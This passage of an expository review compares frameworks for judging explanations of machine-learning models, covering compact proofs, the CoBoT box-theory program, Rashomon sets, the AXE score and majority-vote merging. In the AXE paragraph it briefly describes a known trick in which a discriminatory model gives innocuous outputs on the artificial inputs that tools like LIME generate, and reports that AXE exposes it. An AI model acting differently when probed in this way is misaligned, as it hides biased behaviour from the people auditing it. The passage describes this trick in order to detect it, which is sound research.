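where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. Small changes to such an explanation only make it worse. Both triage rules pass this test under the assumptions used above for Bayes' rule, because adding, dropping or replacing any single literal lowers the score.

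When virtues conflict, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend aiming for the Pareto frontier, the set of explanations that no rival can beat on one criterion without losing on another. Both triage rules are on that frontier, so the framework excludes bad explanations but gives no basis for choosing between the two.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs among the four methods they review. A compact proof uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, and a better explanation gives a higher bound or a shorter proof. Running the model on every input gives the best bound but the longest proof, and it requires no understanding of the model. Nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds from compact proofs for much larger models.

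*Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, applies the views of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Constructive empiricism holds that a scientific theory should be empirically adequate, meaning that it fits what people can observe. A scientist may choose the most useful of several adequate theories without claiming that it is truer. Müller and colleagues consider a theory of a model adequate if it matches every output seen so far, predicts new outputs well enough and can be revised by an algorithm when a new case contradicts it. They treat every other criterion, including brevity, as a matter of the user's needs.

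Their program, CoBoT, builds such a theory out of boxes, each of which gives ranges for a few features and the model's output within those ranges. For each new case, a tool such as LIME identifies the most important features. CoBoT then looks for a box that uses those features and contains the case. If the box has the wrong output, the program breaks it up and merges the pieces again without contradicting any earlier case. For a network that sorts abalone (a shellfish) into three classes, CoBoT processed 1,671 cases and made 328 revisions. The resulting 72 boxes matched the network's output for 87% of unseen cases.

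The two accounts differ most over mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't count an explanation as valid unless it describes how the network computes its output. Müller and colleagues treat that as useful but optional, and they choose the tool for identifying important features by convenience. Their abalone theory had 13 boxes and reached 98% when they used LIME instead of the original tool and allowed up to four features per box. On breast cancer data, LIME found no supporting features for 56% of cases, so Müller and colleagues recommend the original tool for that data.

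This is reasonable if the user only wants to predict the network. But which features a network uses is a fact about the network, so someone who wants to repair it can't choose the answer for convenience. The triage model that adds up points has the same outputs as the exact rule, so a constructive empiricist would accept either description, but a developer needs the description in points to know which number to change. Müller and colleagues have the better case on simplicity, because the evidence for Occam's razor as a guide to truth is weak.

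### Keeping a set of rival explanations

An evaluator can also keep several explanations instead of choosing one. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) calls it explanation multiplicity when several explanations of the same case seem equally plausible. These explanations may describe one model or several equally accurate ones. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that two equally accurate models can produce different explanations for the same prediction, which raises the question of whether the explanations are faithful.

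Different explanations may well all be correct if they describe models that work differently. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), networks with similar performance had noticeably different explanations. Starting training from different random weights tended to change the explanations most, while shuffling the data usually changed them less. But explanation methods can also disagree about a single model, so a difference between two explanations doesn't prove that the models differ.

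*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations should help people choose among equally accurate models, so they should differ when the models do. Common scores discourage such differences because they compare every explanation with an ideal one by the signs and ranks of the features. A model that weights two features 0.7 and 0.3 then has the same ideal explanation as one that weights them 0.5 and 0.3.

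Their alternative, AXE, uses only the features that an explanation ranks highest to find the real cases most similar to a given case, then tries to predict the model's output for that case from its outputs for the similar ones. This helps expose a known trick, in which a discriminatory model gives innocuous outputs on the artificial inputs that tools like LIME generate. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected the trick every time. But as with race in the COMPAS example, a feature the model doesn't use could still score well if it is closely correlated with one the model does use.

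*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) merges competing explanations by majority vote. Language models write many explanations of the same data, and the system splits these into separate claims and keeps those that appear in more than half of the explanations. Li motivates this with simulated credit scores that depend on four factors. Five accurate models gave the factors different importance, and two of the models reversed the true order of a pair. The disagreement was mild, though, since all five models ranked the same two factors first and second, and the reversed pair had nearly equal true importance, at 24 and 25.

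Li uses "fidelity" to mean closeness to the true relationships in the data, so the merged explanation describes the world more than it describes any one model. A vote suits that purpose, as long as the explanations don't share the same mistake, but it is a poor way to explain a particular model. Suppose a hospital trains five equally accurate models and only one refers patients with a fever, a cough and a negative test. The vote drops "fever and cough", which is medically correct, but if the hospital installs the model that refers these patients, its doctors need that model's own explanation.
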